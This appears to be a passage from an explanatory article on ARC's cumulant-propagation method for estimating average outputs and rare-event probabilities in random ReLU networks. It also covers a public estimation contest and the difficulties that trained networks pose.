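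Such a calculation could also change how developers train models. ARC imagines a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. One process would search for situations in which the detector is likely to fire, and another would adjust the model to make that less likely. With ordinary sampling, a catastrophe that never appears in the samples has no influence on the weights. If developers could calculate its probability, they could use even a tiny value to work out which way to adjust the weights.

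Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied an early version of the problem in transformers with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a model would output a particular rare token on prompts drawn from a specified distribution. In one method, they ran ordinary prompts through the model, fitted a bell curve to the internal numbers that determine the output, and estimated the probability from the curve's tail. This method used the network's internals but still relied on an assumption about the tail's shape.

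### Cumulants, one layer at a time

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents a method that uses no samples. ARC's researchers want a quenched average, which is the average output of one network with fixed weights over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithm, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and uses the weights to calculate the cumulants of each layer in turn, through to the output. A layer's second-order cumulants include the variances of its neurons and the covariances between them.

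Each layer takes two steps. Adding up weighted inputs is easy, because the cumulants of the sums follow exactly from those of the inputs. The nonlinear function is harder. Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, its mean is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ),

where g is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. There is a similar formula for the variance.

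Suppose two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

- Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
- After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. For the covariance, the algorithm uses ½ × ½ × 0.6 = 0.15, because each neuron passes on changes in its input half the time. The exact value is 0.18.
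- An output equal to the first neuron minus half the second has a mean of 0.199, which is exact.

The method therefore makes no error in the average for a network with a single hidden layer. When that output passes through another ReLU, the algorithm assigns the output a variance of 0.276, treats it as a bell curve, and computes a mean of 0.324 after the ReLU, whereas the true mean is 0.261.

Most of that error arises because the distribution of a combination of only two neurons is far from a bell curve. In a layer of hundreds of neurons, the distributions of such sums are much closer to bell curves. The covariances between neurons are also small, which makes the shortcut for covariances more accurate. Including third-order and higher cumulants then corrects much of the remaining error. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a layer of n neurons, its mean squared error shrinks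 as 1/n^K.

For a wide enough network of fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm reaches a given accuracy n times faster than sampling, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that high accuracy is required and that the nonlinear function is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the experiments used it. At a width of 256, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four.

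#### Probabilities too small to sample

The researchers then replaced the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. Third-order cumulants matter more here than for an ordinary average. A slight lopsidedness (a skewness of 0.1) raises the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean from 0.13% to about 0.20%.

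The researchers tried the algorithm on 205 random networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, a tester has only a 1% chance of seeing an event with a probability of 1.8 in a million, and seeing it once would make the estimate a hundred times too high. For events this rare, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. It remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695, though at the lowest probabilities no method did much better than guessing zero.

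One of the alternatives was like the bell-curve method that Wu and Hilton had tried. It used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the switch's input, then calculated the tail probability from a bell curve with that mean and variance. Adding a third cumulant, also estimated from samples, gave better results, and calculating all three from the weights gave the best. The higher cumulants therefore contain information about the tail, and calculating them from the weights is more accurate than estimating them from samples with the same amount of compute.

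### The contest on deeper networks

These networks are far simpler than a language model. Their inputs follow a known formula, whereas nobody has a formula for the text that people type. The savings are also measured in arithmetic operations, not running time. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

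Depth is a more basic limit. Sampling error doesn't grow with the number of layers L, but ARC's researchers conjecture that the squared error of their method can grow as (L/n)^K. At a width of 256 and a depth of eight hidden layers, the version that uses fourth-order cumulants already did worse than sampling.

In 2026 ARC and the platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on this, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks 256 neurons wide and must estimate the average outputs within a computing budget. ARC wrote in its announcement that its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but that it was very confident they could be significantly improved. It allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. The next round began in June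 with 32 hidden layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

At that depth, sampling did best among the entries whose designers explained them. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of those entries that a participant compiled in August with the help of a language model, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at 32. Successive doublings of the depth multiplied the method's error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, whereas ARC's conjecture would give a factor of eight each time. The fourth-order version ran out of memory.

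*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), an entry in the contest, describes an estimator built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that combines cumulants with corrections learned from about half a million random networks. The corrections made its squared error nearly five times smaller, but an improved form of sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic was still about four times better. Pepper answers "no, not yet" to the contest's question of whether one can beat running the network many times.

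Pepper also found what limits the estimator. When the estimator received the true means and covariances at every layer, its error fell enough to beat sampling by a factor of 4.7. The formulas for a single layer are therefore good enough, but it is hard to keep the description accurate through 32 layers. Carrying all the third-order cumulants that far would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire computing budget. A summary of them that needed less computation was much less accurate in the deep layers.

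Knowing the weights still helped those who sampled. According to the survey, one team first worked out roughly which neurons are almost always on or almost always off, since those are easy to calculate, and spent its samples on the rest. Others subtracted a calculated estimate from the sampled one to cancel some of the noise, which in one case cut the error by a factor of 2.4. The entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors about a hundred times smaller than the best published method's, but their designers had not explained how they worked by the time of the survey, so nobody else could say whether they used sampling.

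ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover its awards for algorithms rather than scores, favour methods that reason from the weights over those that rely heavily on sampling. The contest scores methods only on estimating averages, the task sampling does best, so its results don't settle which approach would be better at estimating rare events in deep networks.

### What training changes

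In a wide random network, high-order cumulants shrink as the width grows, so the algorithm can ignore them, but training can make some of them large.

Suppose three neurons each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three independent neurons, and only the third-order cumulant differs. Now take twenty independent groups of this kind and a failure that occurs when all sixty neurons are +1. The true probability is 1 in 4²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. An algorithm given only the means and covariances could not distinguish these neurons from sixty independent ones, for which the probability is 1 in 8²⁰, about a million times lower.

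Third-order cumulants would reveal this pattern. But ten neurons can depend on one another in a way that no cumulant below the tenth order reveals, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. Networks do learn such patterns if the task requires it. For example, Michaud and colleagues trained their network on artificial subtasks that each depended on whether the number of ones among three bits was odd or even.

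An algorithm for trained networks would therefore need a way to select which of the many high-order terms to keep. ARC proposes giving it "advice", an extra input that identifies them. The advice would be empty for the random network at the start of training, and a second algorithm would update it after every training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, although ARC doesn't think this idea works quite as stated.

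ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would let an algorithm reasoning from the network's structure estimate averages at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The explanation need not make sense to a human, and it may have to draw on the history of training. Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden triggers, which no feasible test from outside can find, are an extreme case. ARC's researchers think that explaining a network chosen by an adversary will probably require access to the process that chose it. ARC would consider it well worth using as many resources to find the explanation as to train the network if that avoided a catastrophe.

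There is still little evidence from trained networks. ARC's researchers used cumulant propagation to train a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random network sixteen neurons wide. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights. It expects ordinary cumulant propagation to fail on these networks because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.
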